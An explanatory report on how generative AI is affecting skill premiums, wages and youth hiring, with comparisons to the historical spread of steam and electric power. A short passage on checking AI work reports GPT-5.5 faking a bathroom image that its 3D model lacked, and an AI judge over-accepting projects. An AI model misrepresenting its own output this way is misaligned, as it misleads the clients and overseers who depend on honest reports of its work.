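In the American occupations most exposed to AI, an extra year of schooling raises pay by slightly less than it did before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Average pay has changed little. Companies have hired fewer young people for these jobs, though economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

The premium for skill can fall without lower wages or fewer jobs. If AI raises a novice's pay by 20 percent and an expert's by 10 percent, the premium falls even though both earn more. Jobs can also disappear without pay changing, as when a company stops hiring juniors but pays its remaining employees the same as before.

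### What a year of schooling earns

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of a skill price since 2022. It uses about 656,000 wage reports from January 2018 to June 2026, drawn from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The paper ranks occupations by AI exposure, meaning how far an occupation's work overlaps with what AI can do. Its exposure index dates from 2021, so wages after ChatGPT's release could not have influenced it. The paper then compares the most exposed quarter of the ranking, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction laborers and waiters.

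Before the release, each additional year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more hourly pay in the exposed occupations and 1.7 in the least exposed. Afterward, the figure fell to 6.9 in the exposed occupations and stayed at 1.7 in the least exposed. In the full calculation, the fall in the exposed occupations relative to the least exposed was 0.55 log points, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.9.

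Someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague in the same exposed occupation would have earned about 35 percent more before the release and 32 percent more after it. The return to schooling fell by about 7 percent of its earlier value, much less than in two earlier cases. Yamaguchi found that the return to motor skill in the United States fell by 68 percent between 1979 and 1996, and the real price of a horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925. Those falls averaged 6 or 7 percent a year, compared with roughly 2 percent a year for schooling.

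The estimate compares people within occupations, so it leaves out much of what a degree is worth. Workers in the exposed occupations, which often require a degree, earned nearly twice as much before the release as those in the least exposed ones. If AI made it harder for graduates to get jobs as lawyers or developers, the college premium could fall even if the return to schooling stayed the same among people who still held those jobs.

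The return to another year of experience also changed in the exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed. It rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years out of school, stayed about the same for those fifteen years out, and fell by 0.12 log points for those twenty-five years out.

Added up over a career, the changes generally favored experienced workers over beginners. On the curve that Levy Yeyati and his colleagues fitted, a worker with 25 years of experience gained about 2.4 log points relative to someone just starting. The gain was largest at 18 years, at about 2.8 log points. Only people with more than about 36 years of experience did worse than the newest workers.

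### Codified knowledge and practice

Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain these changes with a model of two kinds of knowledge. People can write down codified knowledge and teach it in school, such as the rules of accounting. They gain tacit knowledge only through practice, as when a negotiator learns to read a room. The model treats generative AI as a supply of codified knowledge that adds to what a worker already has:

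output = [a × (E + M)^ρ + (1 − a) × T^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here E is the codified knowledge a worker gained from schooling, M is what AI supplies, and T is knowledge gained from practice. The production function is the same kind that Rendall used for brain and brawn. Pay is proportional to output.

Suppose output is the square root of codified knowledge times practice. Ana has 40 units of codified knowledge from schooling and Ben has 20, and they have equal practice, so Ana produces 41 percent more. If AI gives each of them another 20 units, they have 60 and 40, and Ana's lead shrinks to 22 percent. Both produce more than before, but the return to schooling has fallen because schooling now supplies a smaller share of the codified knowledge each of them uses.

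In this example the return to experience stays the same, because doubling a worker's practice always raises output by 41 percent. The return rises only if the two kinds of knowledge complement each other more strongly, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. In the extreme case, output depends only on the scarcer kind, so once AI supplies plenty of codified knowledge, only practice limits what a worker can do. People learn fastest from practice early in their careers, which would explain why the return to experience rose most at that stage. Explaining the fall later in careers requires the further assumption that some experience consists of routines that AI makes obsolete.

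In the square-root version, AI would need to have added only about 8 percent to the codified knowledge of exposed workers, relative to other workers, for the return to schooling to fall by 7 percent. That is very little compared with what AI models can do. Perhaps pay is slow to adjust, or perhaps much of the return to schooling has little to do with knowledge that AI can supply. Employers may, for example, treat a degree as a sign that someone is reliable.

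Levy Yeyati and his colleagues note that some recent theories instead assume AI supplies tacit or context-specific knowledge, which would make it compete with experience more than with schooling. The fall in the return to schooling fits their own assumption better, but that fall could have other causes, such as employers using new ways to judge applicants.

### How reliable the estimate is

Levy Yeyati and his colleagues repeated the calculation in many ways. The table shows how the result for schooling changed.

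| Version of the calculation | Change in the return to a year of schooling (log points) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 |
| One pay cap applied to every year | −0.53 |
| Each occupation given its own earlier returns to schooling and experience | −0.58 |
| Computer and mathematical occupations left out | −0.49 |
| A different exposure index, based on tasks | −0.42 |
| Census Bureau's assigned values used for top earners | −0.09 |
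| False release date of January 2020, with data to 2021 only | −0.02 |

The main weakness is in how the highest earners' pay is recorded. To protect their privacy, the Census Bureau used to record weekly pay above $2,884.61 as that amount. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, it began replacing high earnings with the average for top earners that month. This affected 11.5 percent of the wage reports in exposed occupations but under 1 percent in the others, so the change in record-keeping could look like a change in how much schooling raises pay.

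The main estimate uses only a minimum value for each hidden wage and assumes that wages follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Using the Census Bureau's averages for the hidden wages instead nearly eliminates the fall. That method is probably misleading, because the assigned values jumped in 2023 and went mostly to highly educated people. Applying the old cap to every year is a fairer test, and the fall remains. Still, the estimated size of the fall depends on an assumption about wages that outside researchers can't see.

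Levy Yeyati and his colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by E. Absawy that combines the same survey with data on AI exposure and reports a rising education premium. They think its result differs from theirs partly because of how Absawy handled top earners. The direction of the change will remain somewhat uncertain until someone with access to the uncapped wages repeats the comparison.

The researchers also compared two groups of occupations that both had low exposure to AI, and found a fall in the return to schooling similar to their main result. This finding is harder to explain away. They discount it because the gap between those two groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT, while the gap in their main comparison was steady. But something other than AI can evidently lower the return to schooling in one group of occupations relative to another.

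The timing also fits poorly with an effect of AI, which should grow as more people use the technology. In the first year after the release, when companies were only starting to use it, the return to schooling fell by 0.91 log points, more than the average for the whole period. The yearly estimates are imprecise, so the early drop may be partly chance, but they don't support extrapolating a steady decline.

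The results for experience are mixed. The pattern holds without the technology sector or with more flexible curves, although the point at which gains turn into losses moves. The early-career rise is much weaker with the task-based index, and there are signs that the late-career decline began before ChatGPT. The mix of workers may also have changed, because companies have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs.

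### Who gains within a job

Experiments can show AI's effects more clearly, because researchers decide who gets to use it. But the experiments measure the quality or quantity of work, and pay may not change with either.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and that novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 percent while the most experienced improved little. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

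On its own, this would lower the pay for experience, since an employer gains less by keeping a veteran. Levy Yeyati and his colleagues found the reverse for workers early in their careers. Both results may be right. The support assistant was trained on millions of past conversations, including those of the firm's best agents, so it could pass on some of what they knew from practice. A general chatbot has not been trained on how a particular law firm handles its clients. The studies also cover different spans of experience, since the support agents gained the equivalent of a few months' experience and the wage data cover whole careers.

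People who work in the same job tend to have similar schooling, so workplace studies offer little evidence on the gap between more- and less-educated people. Cruces and his colleagues therefore ran an experiment outside any company, with 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. Participants answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, which required them to read several documents, find the cause and propose a solution. Some were randomly assigned an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the rest worked alone.

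Among people working alone, the more educated scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated. The more educated participants still used the assistant somewhat more effectively, partly because they wrote more detailed prompts.

Afterward everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who hadn't, so they had learned something, but they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than the more educated AI users. The people who did best on these questions had used the assistant heavily and put sustained effort into the task. Those who had used it heavily with little effort did well on the original task but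 kept less of the benefit.

If employers could get nearly the same work from someone with less schooling and an AI assistant, they would have less reason to pay extra for a degree. By the same reasoning, employers won't pay much more for human strength than it would cost to use a machine. However, the experiment took about 20 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular company or field. It also can't show whether AI narrows pay gaps, because the researchers awarded prizes by comparing each participant only with others who had similar education and the same access to AI.

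Other experiments mostly find that AI helps weaker performers more. Cruces and his colleagues describe a trial with 758 consultants in which the quality of work improved by 43 percent for those who had started in the lower half and by 17 percent for those in the upper half. But data on more than 160,000 software developers show gains mainly among experienced ones, and Kenyan entrepreneurs who received AI business advice gained if they had been doing well and lost if they had been doing badly. AI seems to help weaker workers most when they can use its answer directly, and stronger workers most when someone has to judge whether its advice is good.

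A trial with patent lawyers tested whether people keep these gains. Its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes junior and expert lawyers drafting sections of patents and critiquing existing drafts. Raters judged the work without knowing who had used AI. The newsletter *The Signal* reports that David Autor and his colleagues gave AI to a random selection of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. The quality of their work rose by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

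When the lawyers then worked without AI, those who had been using it still outperformed the others by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. The lasting benefit went mainly to senior lawyers, who were ahead by 0.45 standard deviations. Some juniors did better than before and others worse. According to the SmarterArticles blog essay *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026), juniors on average did not keep their gains.

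Juniors improved most while they had the assistant, so AI narrowed the gap between juniors and seniors in assisted work but left a wider gap when the lawyers then worked alone. Which gap affects pay depends on the job. A firm that always provides AI should care about how well lawyers work with it. A firm that needs lawyers to catch the AI's mistakes, or to argue in front of a client, would still pay extra for a senior lawyer's judgment. The difference between juniors and seniors may also be imprecise, because the sample was only 133 lawyers, divided into smaller groups.

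### Average wages

Levy Yeyati and his colleagues also estimated that a graduate with fifteen years of experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3 percent less than if pay there had moved as it did in the least exposed occupations. People with less schooling lost less. These losses are relative, so graduates' wages didn't necessarily fall. They may also partly reflect unusually strong pay growth for waiters, drivers and laborers, whom employers struggled to find after the pandemic.

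Denmark has better records for studying wages because researchers there can link surveys of AI use to each person's official pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They compared the pay of AI chatbot users with that of similar non-users, before and after the chatbots arrived.

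By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours. The data rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said chatbots made them much more productive.

Lack of use doesn't explain why pay stayed the same. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained employees to use them, 93 percent of workers had tried one and 19 percent said they saved over an hour a day. But 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other work. Their employers may have gotten more value from them for the same pay, or the extra work may have been worth less than it seemed.

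AI users were also more likely to change occupations, often to better-paid ones in which AI was more useful. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people switched to change the average. People about to move to better-paid work may also have been more eager to try new tools.

The Danish result is consistent with the American estimate because Humlum and Vestergaard compare users and non-users within the same occupations, while Levy Yeyati and his colleagues compare occupations. If AI made accounting skills less scarce, clients would pay all accountants less, whether or not they used chatbots, and a comparison of users with non-users would find no difference. The Danish study also measures average earnings, which can stay the same while the return to schooling falls and the return to early experience rises.

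The Danish data end before many companies began using AI agents that complete long tasks on their own. The results concern people using chatbots to help with their work, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an employer can give the whole task to a machine.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. Even these records show no sign of mass job losses. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment at the firms rose by 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by 4 percent.

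Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI fell because companies hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left these jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs, whereas layoffs would have raised it. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mainly ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them, with no such decline where people mostly work through tasks with Claude's help.

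Base pay hardly changed. New hires in jobs exposed to AI started on about the same pay as before, relative to new hires elsewhere. Among people who stayed with their employer, real pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to the young. The data leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. If employers are reluctant to cut starting salaries, weaker demand for workers would first reduce hiring, and a study of wages alone would miss it. Coal companies likewise cut jobs in the 1950s while the miners who remained got raises.

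Average pay could also stay flat if AI raises wages in some occupations and lowers them in others, just as computers raised wages for bookkeepers and lowered them for inventory clerks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The 2022 rise in interest rates is one rival explanation, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them still leaves a gap of about 18 percentage points for young workers between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI.

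Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation matters much more, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, it would hurt occupations with many graduates most, and the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect. It is therefore best to treat the unadjusted and adjusted estimates as a range. AI exposure was also associated with weaker employment among young people in occupations with few graduates, which is hard to explain by worse college education.

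Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. It had returned to its earlier level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and then fell another 17 or 18 points. The end of a pandemic hiring boom can explain the first part of the decline, but not why it continued for more than three years.

The decline looks much smaller in national data, which is a bigger reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell relative to the least exposed by 13 points in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate runs from a relative fall of 5.5 points to a relative rise of 1. The payroll sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent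 the whole country. Many young people whom large firms didn't hire may have found similar work at smaller or newer ones.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use cut back no more than firms that didn't. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that a company adopts AI and then needs fewer juniors. It is weaker evidence against AI having any effect, because a company might stop hiring if it expects AI to do the work soon, and a translation agency might lose customers to chatbots without using one itself.

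Remote work could also explain why companies avoid beginners, who are hard to train and supervise from a distance. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite Lambert and Schindler, who found in online professional profiles and job postings that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson's team applied a similar method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. The two causes are hard to separate because AI can often help with the same jobs that people can do remotely.

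According to Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian parliament, an official report found that employment outcomes for entry-level workers in Australia have mostly held up. Like the payroll study, the report concerns jobs, so it provides no evidence on whether Australian employers now pay less for skill.

### Missing white-collar jobs

Job counts also suggest that white-collar hiring is weak across the American economy. The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report's explanation, quoted in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), is that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

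The actual number of jobs was about 31.9 million, so the shortfall is between 4 and 5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 or so "missing" jobs are growth that the old trend predicted but that never happened, so their number depends on which trend is used.

According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring may also have contributed. Its data show that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. This fits the payroll data, but the share can also fall because companies advertise more senior jobs, and not every advertised job is filled. The report doesn't show a fall in white-collar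 pay.

The gap in unemployment between people with and without degrees has also shrunk, according to another Burning Glass analysis described by Guastella (2026) in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* A graduate's expected income depends on the chance of having a job as well as on the wage, so a degree can lose value before the measured college premium falls.

### Call centers

Call centers are a useful test because AI can already handle many customer questions. If every center improved as much as the one Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, and customers asked the same number of questions, employers would need about 13 percent fewer hours of work.

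In the Philippines, however, call-center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The article cites the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century economic principle that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total use rises. Similarly, canals multiplied the load a horse could tow, but England still needed as many horses.

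AI may also help workers in poorer countries compete for jobs abroad. An early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent, according to research cited in Fortune (2026). Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to the magazine that AI could similarly make it easier to trade labor across countries. If so, American agents could lose work to Filipino agents who use AI, and the growth in the Philippines would be partly a transfer of jobs. But most of the growth since 2016 came before generative AI was in wide use, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect.

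## How fast engines replaced muscle and how fast AI is taking over cognitive tasks

Four years after ChatGPT's release, generative AI has changed average pay very little, but engines took much longer to affect most workers. British coal mines had steam engines in the early 1700s, but most other industries didn't adopt them until after 1850. AI is getting cheaper far faster than engines ever did. But its price affects pay only once it can do the work an employer needs, and companies also have to reorganize before they can use it fully.

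### The price of mechanical power and the price of AI

According to *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy* (Fouquet, 2011), a unit of useful mechanical work in Britain cost about one-sixteenth as much in 2000 as in 1700, after inflation. Much of the early saving came from replacing fodder with coal, which was roughly 20 times cheaper. Until the mid-nineteenth century, steam engines turned less of their energy into work than horses did, but their fuel was cheap enough to make up for it. Between 1850 and 1900, engines became three times as efficient, and the price of steam power fell by three-quarters.

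The average price of power only halved over those fifty years, because many people still used horses. In 1900, farm horses accounted for 35 percent of British spending on power.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of using AI to reach a given score on five tests of math, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

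| | Fall in price | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical power in Britain, 1700–2000 | 16-fold | 0.9% |
| Steam power in Britain, 1850–1900 | 4-fold | 2.7% |
| AI at a fixed test score | 13-fold every year | 92% |
| AI at a fixed score, two years after first reaching it | 4.7-fold every year | 79% |

If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, it takes about 13 months to fall as much as the price of power did over three centuries. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, but even at 5-fold, the same fall would take less than two years.

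Better chips explain only about a sixth of this decline, in proportional terms. The computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026), the research group that also published the 13-fold estimate. Most of the rest of the decline probably comes from more efficient models and competition between the companies selling them.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may be below costs. This could greatly affect future AI prices, but it can't explain much of the fall so far. Even if AI companies had gone from charging their full costs to charging a tenth of them, the subsidy would account for less than one year's decline.

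A more serious problem with the comparison is that thinking, unlike mechanical work, isn't uniform. A joule from a motor is as good as a joule from a horse, so cheaper power was useful to anyone who could connect a machine to it. When last year's AI falls to a thirteenth of its price, it is still useful only for work it could already do. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, so people who want the best available model keep paying more.

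### How much of the work machines can do

Before the Industrial Revolution, animals supplied about 70 percent of Britain's mechanical power, people about 20 percent, and wind and water about 10 percent. By 1950, draft animals supplied almost none of Britain's power, but people and animals still did about 80 percent of the physical work on the world's farms.

Animals had taken over much of the heaviest human work long before engines arrived, so engines in Britain mostly replaced horses. Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world* estimates that a strong man needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand and 65 with a pair of oxen. AI has no equivalent of the horse to replace first, because people do nearly all the office work it could take over.

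The investment firm Sequoia Capital expects cognitive work to follow the path of physical work. According to the firm's *The Cognitive Revolution*, people and animals once did 99 percent of physical work, and about two centuries later machines did 99.9 percent. The starting figure is too high for Britain, where wind and water already did a tenth of the work. The final figure may be right, but it is a poor guide to what happened to jobs. If people did as much physical work as before and machines did a thousand times that amount, people's share would drop to 0.1 percent without anyone losing work.

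Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) used an American government study from the 1890s that compared, step by step, making the same goods by hand and by machine. Even in the machine method, only about half of the steps used steam, water or electric power. That power accounted for between a quarter and a third of the machine method's productivity advantage. A finer division of labor and high-volume production also contributed.

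The closest equivalent for AI is the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result in place of a professional's. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000.

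When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The increase was not due only to better models, because the newer agents also had a desktop with over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized their drafts.

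AI has improved quickly at research too. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

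Longer research tasks are harder for OpenAI's agents, but the Center for AI Safety found that Fable 5 and other models did at least as well on freelance projects that take people a long time as on short ones. The models still can't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Employers therefore can't assume that AI will take over short tasks before long ones.

Since the freelance test, Epoch AI has given stronger models tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the requirements. A month later, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. A model that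 meets two-thirds of the requirements saves less than two-thirds of an employee's work, because someone still has to find and fix the rest.

An AI that succeeded on such tests might still be unable to do a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks in three such tests, including the Remote Labor Index, are well defined and fairly self-contained. A client has already written down what the freelancer should make, and working out what to make can be much of the job.

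AI's limits also differ from those of engines. A spinning machine could do only one task but did it reliably, so a mill owner knew which workers he no longer needed. AI can attempt most office tasks but fails unpredictably at some, so an employer has to keep a person involved in every task unless the errors are easy to spot.

### From invention to wide use

Steam engines spread from one industry to the next as they improved. In *The Role of Energy Technologies in Long Run Economic Growth*, Fouquet dates their main early uses in Britain to the early 1700s for coal mining, the 1750s for blowing air into iron furnaces and the late 1780s for spinning cotton. They became widely used only after 1850, about a century and a half after the first engines.

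In 1900 only 33 percent of American manufacturers used any power source other than muscle, about the same share as in 1880, according to census figures reprinted by Hopkins and Bond in *Power Comparative Summary 1870 To 1900*. But the total capacity of their engines, water wheels and motors more than tripled in those twenty years, as larger factories installed more power while the many small workshops mostly did without it. Atack and Bateman show in *Power in manufacturing* that factories already averaged 1.14 horsepower per production worker in 1869, about as much as 11 men can sustain. Counting firms therefore gives a very different impression of how far mechanization had gone than counting horsepower does.

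Electric motors spread faster but still took decades. In a typical American factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts below the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, and all the shafts turned even when only a few machines were working.

Devine (1983) describes how factories moved away from this system. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy, but the work stayed much the same. The bigger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-story factories. Measured by power, electric motors drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery in 1899, over half by 1920 and 78 percent in 1929, about 45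 years after a factory first used one.

Factory owners had good reason to delay switching to a better source of power. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $8,000 a year to run, while an electric one costs $5,000 to run plus $5,000 a year for the new building and machines. An owner who has already paid for the steam factory saves $2,000 a year by keeping it. A newcomer, however, has to pay for a building and machines either way. If those cost $4,000 a year for steam, the newcomer would pay $12,000 a year in total for steam but $10,000 for electricity, and so chooses electricity. A better technology can therefore spread only as fast as old factories wear out or new firms take their customers. *Power in Manufacturing, 1838-1919* reports, for example, that New England's manufacturers were much slower than those elsewhere to reduce their dependence on water power. This was presumably because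 they had already paid for their dams and wheels.

Engines also took longer to replace muscle because some machines did only one task. A mill that spun yarn by machine still needed hand weavers, and a farmer whose tractor could plow but not weed still needed horses.

AI avoids some of these delays. AI companies pay for most of the machinery, and users can reach it over the internet without constructing a new building. The same model can write a contract, check a spreadsheet and answer a customer's question. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, most workers had tried one within about two years of ChatGPT's release.

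Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In August 2025, almost three years after the release, 9.7 percent of American firms reported in the Census Bureau's business survey that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from 3.7 percent in the fall of 2023. The survey counts a small shop the same as a large corporation, so this figure probably understates how much of the workforce AI had reached, just as the share of manufacturers with power understated power's reach in 1900.

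Much of this early use of AI resembles putting one electric motor on a factory's old shafts. A worker gets a chatbot and does the same job somewhat faster. A company might go further by having agents produce the first version of everything and fewer people review it, but that requires new software, new rules about who can approve what, and different staff.

OpenAI uses AI unusually heavily. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. An earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes researchers running several agents at once. People still set priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release models. OpenAI also warns that its overall research will probably speed up less than individual steps do, because other parts of the process limit the pace.

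### Why cheaper AI does not automatically lower pay

A machine limits what an employer will pay a person only if it does the work equally well. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a professional only if the result isn't good enough. This costs less than hiring the professional straight away if

cost of AI + cost of checking its work < chance of success × professional's price

The average project in the Remote Labor Index is worth about $580, and Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8 percent of them, so an attempt is worth about $92 on average. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. A client who spent that much on every attempt would lose money on average, even before paying anyone to check the work. If AI became free, the client would save about $92 per project, minus the cost of checking. Doubling the success rate would add another $92. For work like this, a higher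 success rate matters far more than another 13-fold drop in price.

Checking can take a lot of effort because poor work may look good. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. Catching this required opening the 3D file and inspecting it. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI to judge the projects, but the AI judge accepted two to three times as many projects from new models as human judges did.

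Once AI can do a task as well as a person, its price becomes a ceiling on pay for that task. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter review, estimates that the model can work as an AI engineer for less than $6 an hour, which is less than a tenth of what a developer on $60 an hour earns. Engines set a much lower ceiling on pay for muscular work, since the electricity for a day of it costs less than a thousandth of a laborer's pay. But the ceiling set by AI is falling far faster.

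Mistakes can also be expensive for whoever is liable for them. If an error in a tax return costs $20,000, and AI makes that error in one of every 200 returns while an accountant makes it in one of every 1,000, using AI adds $80 to the expected cost of each return. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce that $80. An AI company could take on the liability, but it would have to charge for it.

In medicine, law and some kinds of engineering, only a licensed person may approve certain work. This rule protects their role in approving the work better than it protects their pay. If AI lets each accountant do twice as many audits and clients don't want many more, clients will need fewer accountants. Accountants would then have to compete for clients, which could lower their fees even though every audit still needs a signature.

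Even when AI is reliable, the need to reorganize work delays its effect on pay. If eight employees each save an hour a day, a company has saved a full day's work, but it can cut a job only by combining the remaining tasks. Until then, it may keep all eight on the same pay with less to do. Demand for people could fall quickly once AI can do the remaining tasks, as demand for farm horses did once machines could do the last jobs that required them.

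### Robots and driverless cars

Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could look for physical work. Few physical jobs now pay extra for unusual strength, so a lack of muscle would seldom keep them out. Robots could become a bigger obstacle, because they may take over the same jobs.

Until recently, robots improved slowly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control software by its odds of outperforming a fixed reference system. The top-ranked system's odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than 9-fold in the following three months. A ninefold increase would take a system from winning half its contests against the reference to winning nine in ten.

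Playground, which evaluates robot software for other companies, also tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. On the five sets of tasks it has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. On tasks that need precision, the best system's odds of success did not measurably improve for a year, then rose 21-fold.

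General AI models produced much of this improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now rank above every system designed specifically to control robots. If advances in office AI carry over to robots this directly, AI may be able to do physical work soon after it can do office work. Better engines, by contrast, did nothing to mechanize cognitive work such as bookkeeping.

Robots are still slow, and they can't yet reliably do most of the real-world tasks in Playground's tests. The most capable systems are also the most expensive. Playground projects that if recent progress continues, within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, in minutes and for about $12 each. The projection is risky because it extrapolates from only three months of progress. Even if it is right, a worker paid $20 an hour would be cheaper than the robot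 for any task that takes a person less than 36 minutes. So robots would have to get cheaper, as well as more capable, before they held down pay for most manual work.

Driverless cars are further along. Waymo's taxis gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If a full-time taxi driver gives 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers, still a small number nationally. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Sequoia Capital reports a 17-fold reduction in serious injuries.

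Regulators have restricted the cars despite this record. On November 11, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide, leaving that work to human drivers for now. Regulators may restrict a machine that is safer than people on average if it makes mistakes that few people would make.

Driving is therefore a risky choice for a displaced office worker, even though the index that Levy Yeyati and his colleagues used ranks it among the occupations least exposed to AI. That index dates from 2021, before general AI models could control robots. Repair work in people's homes is harder to automate because every house is different. But training as an electrician can take four years, and it pays off only if robots remain worse or more expensive than human electricians for many years afterward. Progress since August has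 made that less certain.

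## What economic models predict when cognitive work is automated first

When engines took over muscular work, people moved into jobs that needed judgment and dexterity, which engines lacked. AI may be able to do most office work before robots can do most physical work. People would then have to move into jobs that need someone to be there in person.

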